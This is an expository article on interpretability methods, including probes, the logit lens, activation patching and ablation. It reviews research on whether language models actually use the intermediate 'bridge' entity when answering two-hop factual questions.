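# Does a language model use the intermediate entity that can be read from its hidden states? Causal tests on two-hop questions

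## Two-hop questions and what it means to use the intermediate step

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, and the first fact gives the subject of the second. An example is "What is the capital of the country where Lyon is?" The first hop goes from Lyon to France, the country it is in, and the second goes from France to Paris, its capital. The question never mentions France. Researchers call this unstated entity the bridge entity, or simply the bridge.

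Large language models often answer such questions correctly without first writing out that Lyon is in France. A model may recall France internally and then recall its capital, which is called composed recall. Or it may use direct recall, a shortcut in which it answers from a learned association between Lyon and Paris, names that often appear together in text, without recalling France. Both give the answer Paris, so counting correct answers doesn't distinguish them. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning in language models, reports evidence for both. Some studies find intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, while others find models that skip the intermediate step.

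Telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computations. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update for every token position and adds it to the vector already there. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Attention heads compute some of the updates by copying information from earlier positions to later ones. Small networks called MLPs compute the rest, working on one position at a time. The output layer then turns the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit of "Paris" relative to the others, the more likely the model is to answer "Paris". Since every position has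 a hidden state after every layer, a model that represents France could do so at the position of "Lyon" or at the end of the question, in an early layer or a late one.

### Reading the bridge

A popular way to look for the intermediate entity in hidden states is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes those states as input. A researcher collects the states a model produces for many city names, labels each state with the city's country, trains the probe on some of the cities and tests it on the others. If the probe predicts the right country for the held-out cities, the states carry information about the country. Most probes are linear, meaning they only measure how far a state points in certain directions, so they can do little complex computation of their own.

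The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's output layer directly to a hidden state from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers, and ranks words by the resulting scores. For example, "France" might rank near the top at the position of "Lyon". The method finds a bridge only where the model already stores it in roughly the format of its output words, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent.

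A third kind of readout uses another language model to describe the hidden state in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) describe the main designs in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes and SelfIE insert one hidden state into a model while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and use its continuation as the description. Latent interpretation tuning trains the describing model on questions and answers about hidden states, and gives it the hidden states from a whole text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) broadened the training data so that the describing model could take arbitrary questions. Natural language autoencoders, a more recent approach listed in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), train one model to write a description and a second to rebuild the hidden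 state from it.

### Changing the bridge

These methods can show that a bridge entity is readable, but none of them tests whether the answer depends on it. A bridge counts as used only if changing its representation, and nothing else, changes the answer in the way the second fact predicts. For example, if the second hop asks for a country's capital, replacing the representation of France with that of Spain should change the answer from Paris to Madrid.

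The basic technique is activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces a chosen state with the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the model handles the landmark. The result depends on the prompts. If the saved states come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure shows where the model handles the language of the prompt instead.

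A swap is an intervention that replaces the bridge with another entity of the same kind. It is hard to replace only the bridge. Copying a late hidden state from a question about Seville into the question about Lyon may well make the model answer Madrid, but perhaps only because the copied state already contained Madrid. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem in Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. The prompts were lists from which the model had to infer the task, so the correct continuation of "Lausanne, Bern. Okinawa, Tokyo. Florence," was Rome. In the source prompts, which supplied the patch, the correct answer was a telephone code instead, so "Oshawa" called for the code of Canada. Copying the output of a few attention heads from such a run pushed the model towards Ottawa. One set of trials patched just two heads, from prompts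 that matched universities to telephone codes into prompts that matched cities to capitals. The capital of the source's country became the top answer more than 40% of the time and reached the top ten at least 73% of the time, whereas it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands without the patch. The heads must have carried the country, since the source prompt never called for a capital.

Ablation removes a representation without substituting another entity's. The crudest form overwrites the representation with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to use the average state over many texts, since zero has no special meaning in the model. A finer form finds the directions along which a probe reads the country and removes only the hidden state's components along them. Any of these methods can create a state the model would never produce by itself, and that alone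 may make the answer worse. A careful experiment therefore also removes an equal number of random directions and compares the results.

When a swap doesn't change the answer, the model may not be using the bridge entity, or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer or made too weak a change. A null result therefore needs a positive control, which is an intervention known to change the answer if the method works. One option is to replace the entire hidden state at the position of "Lyon" with that of "Seville" before the first layer, because this amounts to asking a different question.

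### Three ways from Lyon to Paris

Leaving aside the details of layers and heads, there are three causal structures to distinguish:

- **Bridge route only:** Lyon → France → Paris.
- **Shortcut only:** Lyon → Paris. The model may still represent France (Lyon → France), but nothing leads from there to the answer.
- **Both in parallel:** Lyon → France → Paris, and at the same time Lyon → Paris.

| Structure | Swap France for Spain | Ablate France |
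|---|---|---|
| Bridge route only | Answer becomes Madrid | Paris loses its support and the answer fails |
| Shortcut only | Answer stays Paris | Answer stays Paris |
| Both in parallel | Madrid gains and Paris loses; the stronger route decides | Paris loses part of its support and may still win |

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) distinguishes the direct effect of a cause from its indirect effect through an intermediate variable. Its example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which in turn affects the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of this aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of the drug when aspirin is held at the level the patient would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect of changing the aspirin to the level the patient would have taken with the drug, while withholding the drug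 itself. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applies these definitions to language models, with an edit to the prompt in place of the drug and a neuron or attention head in place of the aspirin. Unlike a patient, who can't be both treated and untreated, a model can be run on the same sentence under any number of interventions.

For the Lyon question, let M(subject, bridge) be the logit of Paris minus the logit of Madrid when the text names that subject and the hidden state holds that bridge. Then, for a change from Lyon to Seville:

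- Total effect = M(Seville, Spain) − M(Lyon, France)
- Direct effect = M(Seville, France) − M(Lyon, France)
- Indirect effect = M(Lyon, Spain) − M(Lyon, France)

A perfect swap measures the indirect effect. The text still names Lyon, but the bridge is what it would have been if the text had named Seville.

In a linear system the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but Pearl shows that in general they need not. Take a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing either, so is the indirect effect, and yet the treatment cures the patient. An exact sum is still available if one measures the direct part after the bridge has changed, a split that *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) writes out. Here it reads:

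Total effect = [M(Seville, Spain) − M(Lyon, Spain)] + [M(Lyon, Spain) − M(Lyon, France)]

Vig and colleagues found that for gender bias in GPT-2, the sum of the effects along each route was close to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so non-linear. Adding these effects is therefore a fair first approximation, but the sum isn't guaranteed to match the total.

### An example with invented numbers

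Suppose both routes are active, with these made-up numbers. The bridge route adds 4 to the logit of the capital of whichever country is in the hidden state. The shortcut from Lyon adds 2 to the logit of Paris in one model and 5 in another. Every other contribution is zero, Paris and Madrid are the only candidates, and an ablation removes the bridge completely without affecting anything else.

| | Shortcut adds 2 | Shortcut adds 5 |
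|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Paris 6, Madrid 0 (Paris 99.8%) | Paris 9, Madrid 0 (Paris 99.99%) |
| Swap France for Spain | Paris 2, Madrid 4 (Madrid 88%) | Paris 5, Madrid 4 (Paris 73%) |
| Ablate France | Paris 2, Madrid 0 (Paris 88%) | Paris 5, Madrid 0 (Paris 99.3%) |

The swap changes the answer to Madrid in the first model but only shifts the probabilities in the second. The bridge has the same effect on the logits in both, reducing Paris's lead over Madrid by 8, from 6 to −2 in the first model and from 9 to 1 in the second. An experimenter who recorded only the top answer would conclude that only the first model uses the bridge. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between logits more than accuracy or probability. Updates in the residual stream add up, so a component can easily contribute a fixed number of logits, but the same contribution may move a probability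 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Whether the answer changes also depends on how strongly Spain is inserted. At twice its natural strength, it raises Madrid's logit to 8 in the second model, enough to beat the shortcut.

Ablating the bridge leaves Paris as the top answer in both models, even though the bridge route was active in both and supplied two thirds of the evidence in the first. The first model therefore passes the swap test and "fails" the ablation test, and both results are correct. The swap shows only that the bridge can drive the answer. This model's original answer didn't depend on the bridge, because the shortcut alone would have produced Paris. The Gemma result has the same limit when taken alone. It shows that a country inserted through two heads can steer the model to a capital, but only a removal test can show what the model would answer if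 those heads carried no country.

Removal tests have their own weakness, which is that they can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. In the invented example, ablating France at least lowers the Paris logit by 4 units, but in a real network even that drop may not appear. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with a case from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, so removing the rocks one at a time makes it look as if neither had any effect. The same thing happens in the invented example if a later component passes on at most 4 units of support for Paris, however much it receives. The shortcut supplies 5 units by itself, so ablating France leaves the logits unchanged.

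Backup components produce a similar effect. They contribute little while the main component works and take over when an experimenter disables it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, the experimenter would measure a loss of 1.2 units instead of 4.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Mueller grants that when several components of a network promote the same behaviour, their effects are often additive, so each has a detectable effect. In 2024 Mueller knew of documented backup components in large language models but of no demonstrated two-rocks case. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore still weak evidence that the model doesn't use the component. Mueller recommends both removing a representation where it is active and injecting it where it is not. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the reasoning with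 logic gates. If either of two components is enough (an OR gate), disabling one changes nothing, but restoring one in a run where both are broken brings the behaviour back. If both are needed (an AND gate), disabling one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is stricter, asking that patching restore the behaviour, ablation destroy it, and the effect carry over to examples outside the original set.

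### Readable but idle

In the shortcut-only structure, a probe can read France from the hidden states even though France plays no part in producing the answer. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can easily come to encode information that doesn't help with its task. They trained sentence models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest model's sentence vectors with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% after training on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 84% to 60%, which is still above chance.

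Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from the hidden states of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe, and repeated this until no probe could do better than guessing. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from what was left. A probe could read the part of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, compared with 90% after removing the same number of random directions. A probe could also read the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not reduce word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing the ends of phrases did not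 reduce it either. Across the six properties they tested, how accurately a probe could read a property was unrelated to how much removing it reduced word prediction accuracy.

This evidence is limited because the removals just described took place at the last layer, with the predicted word in the input. When Elazar and colleagues masked that word, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered performance by about a point, and removing it from the middle layers did more damage than removing it elsewhere. A property may therefore stay readable after the model has finished using it. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered what an earlier removal had taken out.

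More recently, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a small puzzle-solving network. A probe could read facts such as broken Sudoku rules from the network's internal state with about 90% accuracy, but removing the probe's directions did no more damage than removing random ones. Wiping one half of the state throughout a Sudoku run, however, lowered accuracy by 19 points, so the network evidently relied on the state in some way that the probe's directions did not capture. The same could happen with France. If ablating a probe direction has no effect, that does not prove the model used a shortcut.

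A bridge entity can be readable from the hidden states without the model using it to answer the question, for several reasons. It may be a by-product of next-word prediction. Text that mentions Lyon often goes on to mention French names and affairs, so encoding France helps the model predict the next words whatever the question is. The bridge may also sit at a position that no later component reads from, as one readable copy of the country does in Qwen2.5-7B. Or it may be encoded in a form that the second hop cannot use. For instance, the layers that supply capitals may respond only to the representation of France that the model forms when the word "France" appears in the text.

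The remaining possibility is that the bridge was never in the hidden state, and the decoder supplied it. A describing model that recovers the word "Lyon" from a hidden state can infer that Lyon is in France. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion and count it among the main obstacles to evaluating such models. A probe with enough capacity could similarly memorise which country each city is in, which is the reason to test it on cities that were not in its training data. The logit lens only applies the model's own output layer, so it cannot add this knowledge.

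Li and colleagues tested how well questions could be answered through text inversion, which reconstructs the input text from hidden states. They first had describing models answer questions about single facts, such as a country's currency, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Latent interpretation tuning got 64% right on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same Llama model also got 64% when given only the original text and the question. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This did about as well as the describing model on most of the six kinds of fact. The hidden states therefore held enough of the input for a describing model to answer from its own knowledge, though this does not prove that it always does so.

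Repeated sampling helps filter out a different kind of error, answers that the describing model makes up. When Bauer and colleagues had a describing model name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3% but discarded four fifths of the cases. Agreement between samples doesn't detect text inversion, because a decoder that has recovered "Lyon" can answer "France" every time. A better check is to use a first hop where the two models' knowledge differs. In a test of this kind by Li and colleagues, the describing models often reported their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study.

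## The first large test: making the bridge easier to read and watching the answer

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether making the bridge easier to read from the hidden states moves the answer in the direction that composed recall predicts. Their main example is the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The bridge is Stevie Wonder, and the answer is his mother's name, Lula. Every two-hop prompt in the study has a one-hop partner that names the bridge, in this case "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model that recalls Stevie Wonder and then his mother should complete both prompts similarly.

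The dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 such pairs, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The pairs fall into 52 types, such as the birth city of a novel's author or the stock exchange that lists a video game's developer. The study tested LLaMA-2, Meta's open model family, as released, in three sizes with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B).

The selection rules did little to exclude shortcuts, and some prompts have one. For example, the answer to "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" is Somalia, which a model can copy from the prompt without knowing who the president is. The same group later built a dataset designed to exclude shortcuts.

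### The first hop: how readable is Stevie Wonder?

To measure the first hop, Yang and colleagues defined an entity recall score, which is the logit lens turned into a number. Let x be the hidden state after some layer at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". Then:

EntRec(x) = log softmax(LayerNorm(x) · W)["Stevie"]

W is the model's output-layer matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling the model normally applies just before it. Softmax turns the resulting logits into probabilities. The score is the log probability of "Stevie", the first token of the bridge's name. It is never above zero, and a higher score means a more readable bridge.

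A single score is hard to interpret, because some tokens are more probable than others whatever the prompt. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered one that no longer describes the bridge, and counted how often the original had the higher score. If the description made no difference, that would happen about half the time.

The experiment used two kinds of altered prompt. The first replaced the song, changing "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Thriller'". A model could pass this test through word association alone, since "Superstition" and "Stevie Wonder" often appear together. The second kept the song and replaced the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". This test is stricter because both prompts contain the title, so any difference in the result must come from the word "singer".

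### The second hop: nudging the hidden state

The second test needs a measure of how closely the model's output for the two-hop prompt resembles its output for the one-hop prompt. Let p₁(i) be the probability that the model gives token i after the one-hop prompt, and p₂(i) the probability it gives the same token after the two-hop prompt. The consistency score is:

CnstScore = ½ Σ p₁(i) log p₂(i) + ½ Σ p₂(i) log p₁(i)

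Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Each is a negative cross-entropy, so it falls when one distribution assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under the other.

Suppose the one-hop prompt gives Lula 80% and Mary 20%. If the two-hop prompt gives each 50%, the score is −0.80. If it gives the same 80% and 20%, the score rises to −0.50. If it gives 90% and 10%, the score rises further, to −0.45, so a two-hop output also scores higher when it is more confident than the one-hop output.

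Yang and colleagues preferred this to checking for the correct answer because a model can compose two facts and still be wrong. For example, if a model has wrongly learned that Stevie Wonder's mother is Mary, it should answer "Mary" to both prompts if it composes the facts.

The intervention then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the two-hop prompt and take the hidden state x at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" after one chosen layer.
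2. Compute the gradient ∇EntRec(x), the direction in which a small change to x raises the entity recall score fastest.
3. Replace x with x + α∇EntRec(x), where α sets the size of the nudge, and let the remaining layers run.
4. Compute the consistency score of the new output, and find its slope with respect to α at α = 0.
5. Count the prompt as a success if the slope is positive, meaning that making "Stevie" slightly more readable brings the output closer to that for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

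By the chain rule, this slope is the dot product of the gradients of the entity recall score and the consistency score at x. It is positive when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Two unrelated directions are equally likely to be less or more than 90 degrees apart, so the chance level is again 50%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this with a copy of LLaMA-2 7B with random weights.

### Results

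For each test, the table gives the share of prompts that succeeded at the best layer, with that layer in brackets. Layers are numbered from 0, so the models' last layers are 31, 39 and 79.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 50% | 71% (31) | 72% (39) | 78% (79) |
| First hop, relation replaced | 50% | 63% (20) | 64% (36) | 76% (75) |
| Second hop | 50% | 64% (30) | 65% (14) | 61% (40) |
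| Both hops, song replaced | 25% | 46% (30) | 43% (35) | 45% (73) |
| Both hops, relation replaced | 25% | 38% (30) | 37% (35) | 43% (74) |

The evidence for the first hop is stronger, but its highest figures come from a layer where the bridge can't affect the answer. When the song was replaced, the score peaked at the last layer in all three models, and no later layer uses the hidden state there. At that layer, the entity recall score is just the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next if the prompt stopped after "Superstition". In the two larger models, the nudge worked most often around a third or half of the way through the layers, well before the bridge was most readable.

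A prompt counted as showing both hops only if it passed both tests at the same layer. Yang and colleagues compare the result with a chance level of 25%, which assumes that each hop succeeds half the time. But each hop succeeds more often than that on its own. In the 7B model, multiplying the two peaks (71% and 64%) gives 45%, close to the observed 46%. For the larger models, the products are 47% and 48%, slightly above the observed rates. The comparison is rough because the peaks fall at different layers, but it gives little sign that the second hop succeeded more often on prompts where the first hop did. If the model were passing the bridge from one hop to the next, one might expect a clearer link.

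Success rates varied widely by type of question. For the 38 prompts that identify a country by its anthem and ask for its president, the first hop succeeded every time in the 70B model when the anthem was replaced, and the second hop succeeded on 82%. The second hop also succeeded on 82% of the 1,122 prompts asking who founded the university a person attended. Only 5 of the 52 types exceeded 80% second-hop success in the 70B model, compared with 10 in the 7B model.

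The paper's headline result is that up to 23% of types show strong evidence of the whole route, "occurring in more than 80% of the cases". The 23% figure represents 12 types in the 70B model, which passed a threshold of 64%, or 80% squared. A type could therefore qualify even if more than a third of its prompts failed one of the tests.

### Does the second hop improve with size?

The first hop became more common as the models grew, particularly under the stricter test, where it rose from 63% to 76%. The second hop stayed between 61% and 65%. Yang and colleagues thought this might indicate a basic limitation of current architectures or training, and that it might explain an earlier finding by Ofir Press and colleagues that, as models grow, they improve faster at recalling single facts than at combining them.

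Later results make a fixed limit on composition look unlikely. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Without any written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31%. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and found that the ability began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even in those runs, adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing.

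These are measurements of accuracy, but Yang and colleagues measured the share of prompts with a positive slope. That share doesn't depend on how steep the slopes are, so it could stay the same even if a larger model answered far more two-hop questions correctly.

### What a positive slope can show

The nudge test changes the hidden state and records an effect on the output, which a probe cannot do. But the change is infinitesimal, and the test records only the direction of the effect. In the invented Lyon example, strengthening France raises the logit of Paris whether the shortcut contributes 2 units or 5, and would do so even if the bridge route contributed only a hundredth of a unit. Yang and colleagues were looking for evidence that the bridge route exists, and they acknowledge that it may not be the one that mainly determines the output.

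The slope can also be positive for reasons unrelated to Stevie Wonder's mother. Nudging a hidden state towards "Stevie" may also move it towards names in general, and shifting the output towards people's names will often make it more like the output of the one-hop prompt. The score also uses only the first token, which Stevie Wonder shares with Stevie Nicks. A random network is too weak a control because it has learned nothing about names. A better control would nudge the trained model towards a different singer and check that its output moves less towards that of the one-hop prompt.

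The test can also miss cases where the model does use the bridge. The second hop may depend on a different direction or position from the one that the nudge changed, or the bridge may already be so strong that adding to it changes nothing. Yang and colleagues tested one layer at a time and suggest that their results may be a lower bound on the model's ability. But false positives push the figures up, so the results are not necessarily a lower bound.

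A consistent answer can also be wrong. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Yang and colleagues repeated the second-hop test using the log probability of the correct answer instead of the consistency score. They used the 17,231 prompts whose one-hop partners all three models completed correctly. The peaks were slightly lower, at 60%, 62% and 59%, and again did not rise with model size. So the nudge tends to make the correct answer more likely, and the original result was not due only to the choice of consistency score.

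A second check is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues compared prompts whose one-hop partner the models answered correctly with prompts whose partner they answered incorrectly, matching the two groups by type of question. The nudge raised consistency about equally often in both groups, with the frequency peaking at 62% to 65% in the first and 61% to 65% in the second. Composed recall could explain this, because a model that has stored a wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother should use that name in both prompts. But if the model has stored no name for her, its one-hop output may be little more than a spread of plausible names, and a general push towards names would raise consistency just as well.

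Swapping Stevie Wonder for, say, Michael Jackson would help to separate these explanations. If the model uses the bridge, the answer should move from Lula towards Katherine, the name of Jackson's mother. Neither a general push towards names nor a shortcut from the song would specifically favour Katherine. A swap is also a large enough change to show whether the bridge can overcome the other support for Lula. Researchers at Anthropic later tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

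*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) made a replacement of this kind in models that take images as well as text. Each question showed a national flag and asked for a fact about that country's capital, so the model had to identify the country and then its capital. Across 40 cases, replacing only the part of the hidden state that represented the country could redirect the final answer. Replacing the representation of the capital as well redirected the answer more reliably, which suggests that some information favoring the original capital remained after the first replacement.

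## Questions chosen so that memorised associations cannot answer them

The nudge test looked for a bridge route inside the model but left any shortcut available. Another approach is to choose questions for which the model has no shortcut. If the training text never mentioned a question's subject together with its answer, and the answer is hard to guess, a model that answers correctly has probably combined two facts. This approach needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot see.

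### How SOCRATES excludes shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built the SOCRATES dataset on this principle. Their running example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American and many pages mention both her and the United States, so a model could answer correctly from that association without using the bridge.

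The first filter therefore drops a question if its subject and answer may have appeared together in training text. Most developers don't publish that text, so Yang, Kassner and colleagues searched public corpora instead and used Google Search as a further check. They also ran a check with OLMo, an open model whose training text is public.

A second filter removes questions whose answers a model could guess. The United States hosted four of the 30 Summer Games up to 2024, more than any other country, so a model that always answered "the United States" would be right for 13% of them. A model can also guess from partial matches between names. For example, it could name the city of the University of Chicago without having learned where the university is.

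The last check is whether the model knows each fact separately. If it can't say when Johansson was born, or who hosted the 1984 Games, its failure on the combined question reveals nothing about its ability to combine facts. The main measure, latent composability, therefore counts only questions for which the model knows both facts:

Latent composability = (questions where both single facts and the two-hop answer are right) ÷ (questions where both single facts are right)

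"Latent" here means that the model writes no intermediate steps. A model that knows both facts for 1,000 questions and answers 50 of the two-hop versions scores 5%. Ofir Press and colleagues called the other 95% the compositionality gap, a term that *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces to their 2023 paper. Knowing fewer facts doesn't lower a small model's score, but two models' scores come from different sets of questions.

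### 80% for countries, 5% for years

The best models of 2024 reached about 80% latent composability when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An average over all the questions would mostly reflect the mix of bridge types in the dataset.

The models did much better when they could write out their reasoning. Once a model has written "1984", the second hop starts from a word in the text, as it would in a one-hop question. The low score for years therefore comes from the difficulty of going from Johansson to 1984 to the host country without writing anything in between, not from missing facts or a general inability to connect them.

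Yang, Kassner and colleagues also used Patchscopes to test whether the bridge was readable in Mistral 7B, a small open model. Patchscopes recovered the bridge more often for question types with higher latent composability. Composed recall predicts this pattern, but it is a correlation across question types and could arise even if readability made no difference to any single answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bridge is readable in 60 of 100 country questions and 20 of 100 year questions, and that the model answers 80 of the country questions and 5 of the year questions correctly. It could be right on 48 of the 60 country questions with a readable bridge and 32 of the 40 without one, which is 80% of each group. It could likewise be right on 1 of the 20 year questions with a readable bridge and 4 of the 80 without one, which is 5% of each group. The question type with more readable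 bridges would then also have more correct answers, but within each type the model would be equally accurate with or without a readable bridge.

Both could easily have a common cause. Country names are common words, which might make countries easier for Patchscopes to name and, separately, make facts about them easier to recall. Even a correlation across individual questions would not rule one out, because a famous subject may have both a more readable bridge and a better-learned shortcut.

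In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe the Patchscopes result as distinguishing valid reasoning from shortcuts, but the experiment compared bridge types in a dataset that already excluded suspected shortcuts. They also report that performance falls by nearly a factor of three when direct shortcuts are removed, and conclude that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. But the filter probably removes easier questions as well as shortcuts, because subjects that appear alongside the answer in training text tend to be well known. This may explain some of the fall.

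### Sorting individual questions

In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, a separate group, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), tried to determine which route a model takes on each question. They first sorted questions by masking parts of them. An example could be "What language do people mainly speak in the country where Machu Picchu is?" If the model still answers "Spanish" with "Machu Picchu" masked, the rest of the wording was enough, and if it does so with the relations masked, the name was enough. They also replaced words with synonyms, and treated a changed answer as a sign that the model had memorised the exact wording.

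A question counted as latent reasoning if it passed all these tests, the model recalled both single facts, and its written reasoning included the bridge entity. The dataset for LLaMA-2 7B held 4,728 two-hop questions. Yang, Sun and colleagues classed 1,878 of them (40%) as shortcuts and 328 (7%) as latent reasoning. More than half were in neither group. The largest group of shortcuts, 1,018 questions, came from associations between subject and answer.

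They then looked for a difference in the hidden states. At the last token of the subject, they applied the logit lens and took the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. The attribute rate of the bridge, AR(bridge), is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about the bridge, after filtering out common words. AR(answer) is the same for the answer. Their classifier, the attribute rate ratio, compares the two:

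ARR = log(AR(bridge) ÷ AR(answer))

The table gives the average attribute rates for LLaMA-2 7B and the natural logarithm of their ratio. A positive value means latent reasoning, and zero or a negative value means a shortcut. The middle row comes from a further experiment, which fine-tuned the model on text that put subjects and answers together.

| Questions | AR(bridge) | AR(answer) | Log ratio |
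|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | 58% | 38% | 0.42 |
| Latent reasoning, after fine-tuning | 27% | 37% | −0.32 |
| Shortcut | 5% | 35% | −1.95 |

The fine-tuning result is the most informative of these, because the questions stay the same and only the training changes. Teaching the model a shortcut made the bridge much less readable and left the answer about as readable as before. The comparison between the original two sets is harder to interpret. Only the latent-reasoning set was restricted to questions for which the model knew both single facts, so some bridges in the shortcut set may have been unreadable because the model didn't know them.

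Across eight models, the classifier agreed with the masking tests on 86% to 92% of questions. This overstates how well it finds latent reasoning, because shortcuts are much more common. With LLaMA-2 7B, it correctly labelled 88% of the latent-reasoning set (about 288 questions) but mislabelled 10% of the shortcut set (about 182 questions) as latent reasoning. So only around 61% of the questions it labelled as latent reasoning would have belonged in that set. The masking tests are also an imperfect standard. A correct answer to a masked question shows that the shortcut is sufficient, but the model may still use the bridge route as well when given the whole question.

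Yang, Sun and colleagues went beyond correlation with a kind of ablation. They lowered the logits of bridge-related words at the subject's position, converted the altered logits back into a hidden state, and let the model continue. On the latent-reasoning set, this substantially reduced the probability of the correct answer, more so in the 7B model than in the 13B. But when choosing which words to suppress, they excluded words related to the subject and not words related to the answer. For the Machu Picchu question, the procedure could therefore suppress words about the Spanish language along with words about Peru. They also report the result only for the latent-reasoning set. A comparison with the shortcut set would have made the evidence stronger, because the edit should do much less harm there if it specifically removes a bridge that the model uses.

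### Shortcuts that a filter can miss

Filtering by co-occurrence can both miss memorised associations and discard usable questions. A pair of names may be absent from the public corpora but appear together in a company's licensed books, or in pages that use a nickname. A strict filter also discards questions that the model would have answered by composed recall, since a single shared page among billions is unlikely to teach a model the association.

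A model can also learn a shortcut without ever seeing the subject and the answer together, which is harder to rule out. Imagine an obscure novelist called Haruto Sakamoto, and a question about the currency of the country he comes from. No text mentions both him and the yen, but the model's training data contains thousands of similar names in texts about Japan, and many of those texts mention yen. The name alone makes "yen" a good guess. A filter for answers that are common overall might not catch this, because the guess depends on the subject.

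This may not count as a shortcut, because the name may promote "yen" through a representation of Japan, and no choice of questions can settle whether it does. Names indicate countries much more often than years, which may explain part of the difference between 80% and 5%.

Synthetic facts avoid the co-occurrence problem because no earlier text could have linked the subject to the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two synthetic facts, but could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one. The successes are good evidence that the models recalled two facts and combined them. The failures are harder to interpret, because a model may store a fact learned in a short round of fine-tuning differently from one learned from many contexts.

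### Accuracy in 2026

The 2024 scores are out of date. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, the source of the 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for Claude Opus 4, reports 9.7% for the older GPT-4. Its dataset excludes shortcuts by using numbers to join unrelated subjects. For example, Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but there is no particular reason for a text to mention Tesla and radon together. Each question template has enough possible answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The dataset also avoids familiar phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson, turning a two-hop question into a one-hop question.

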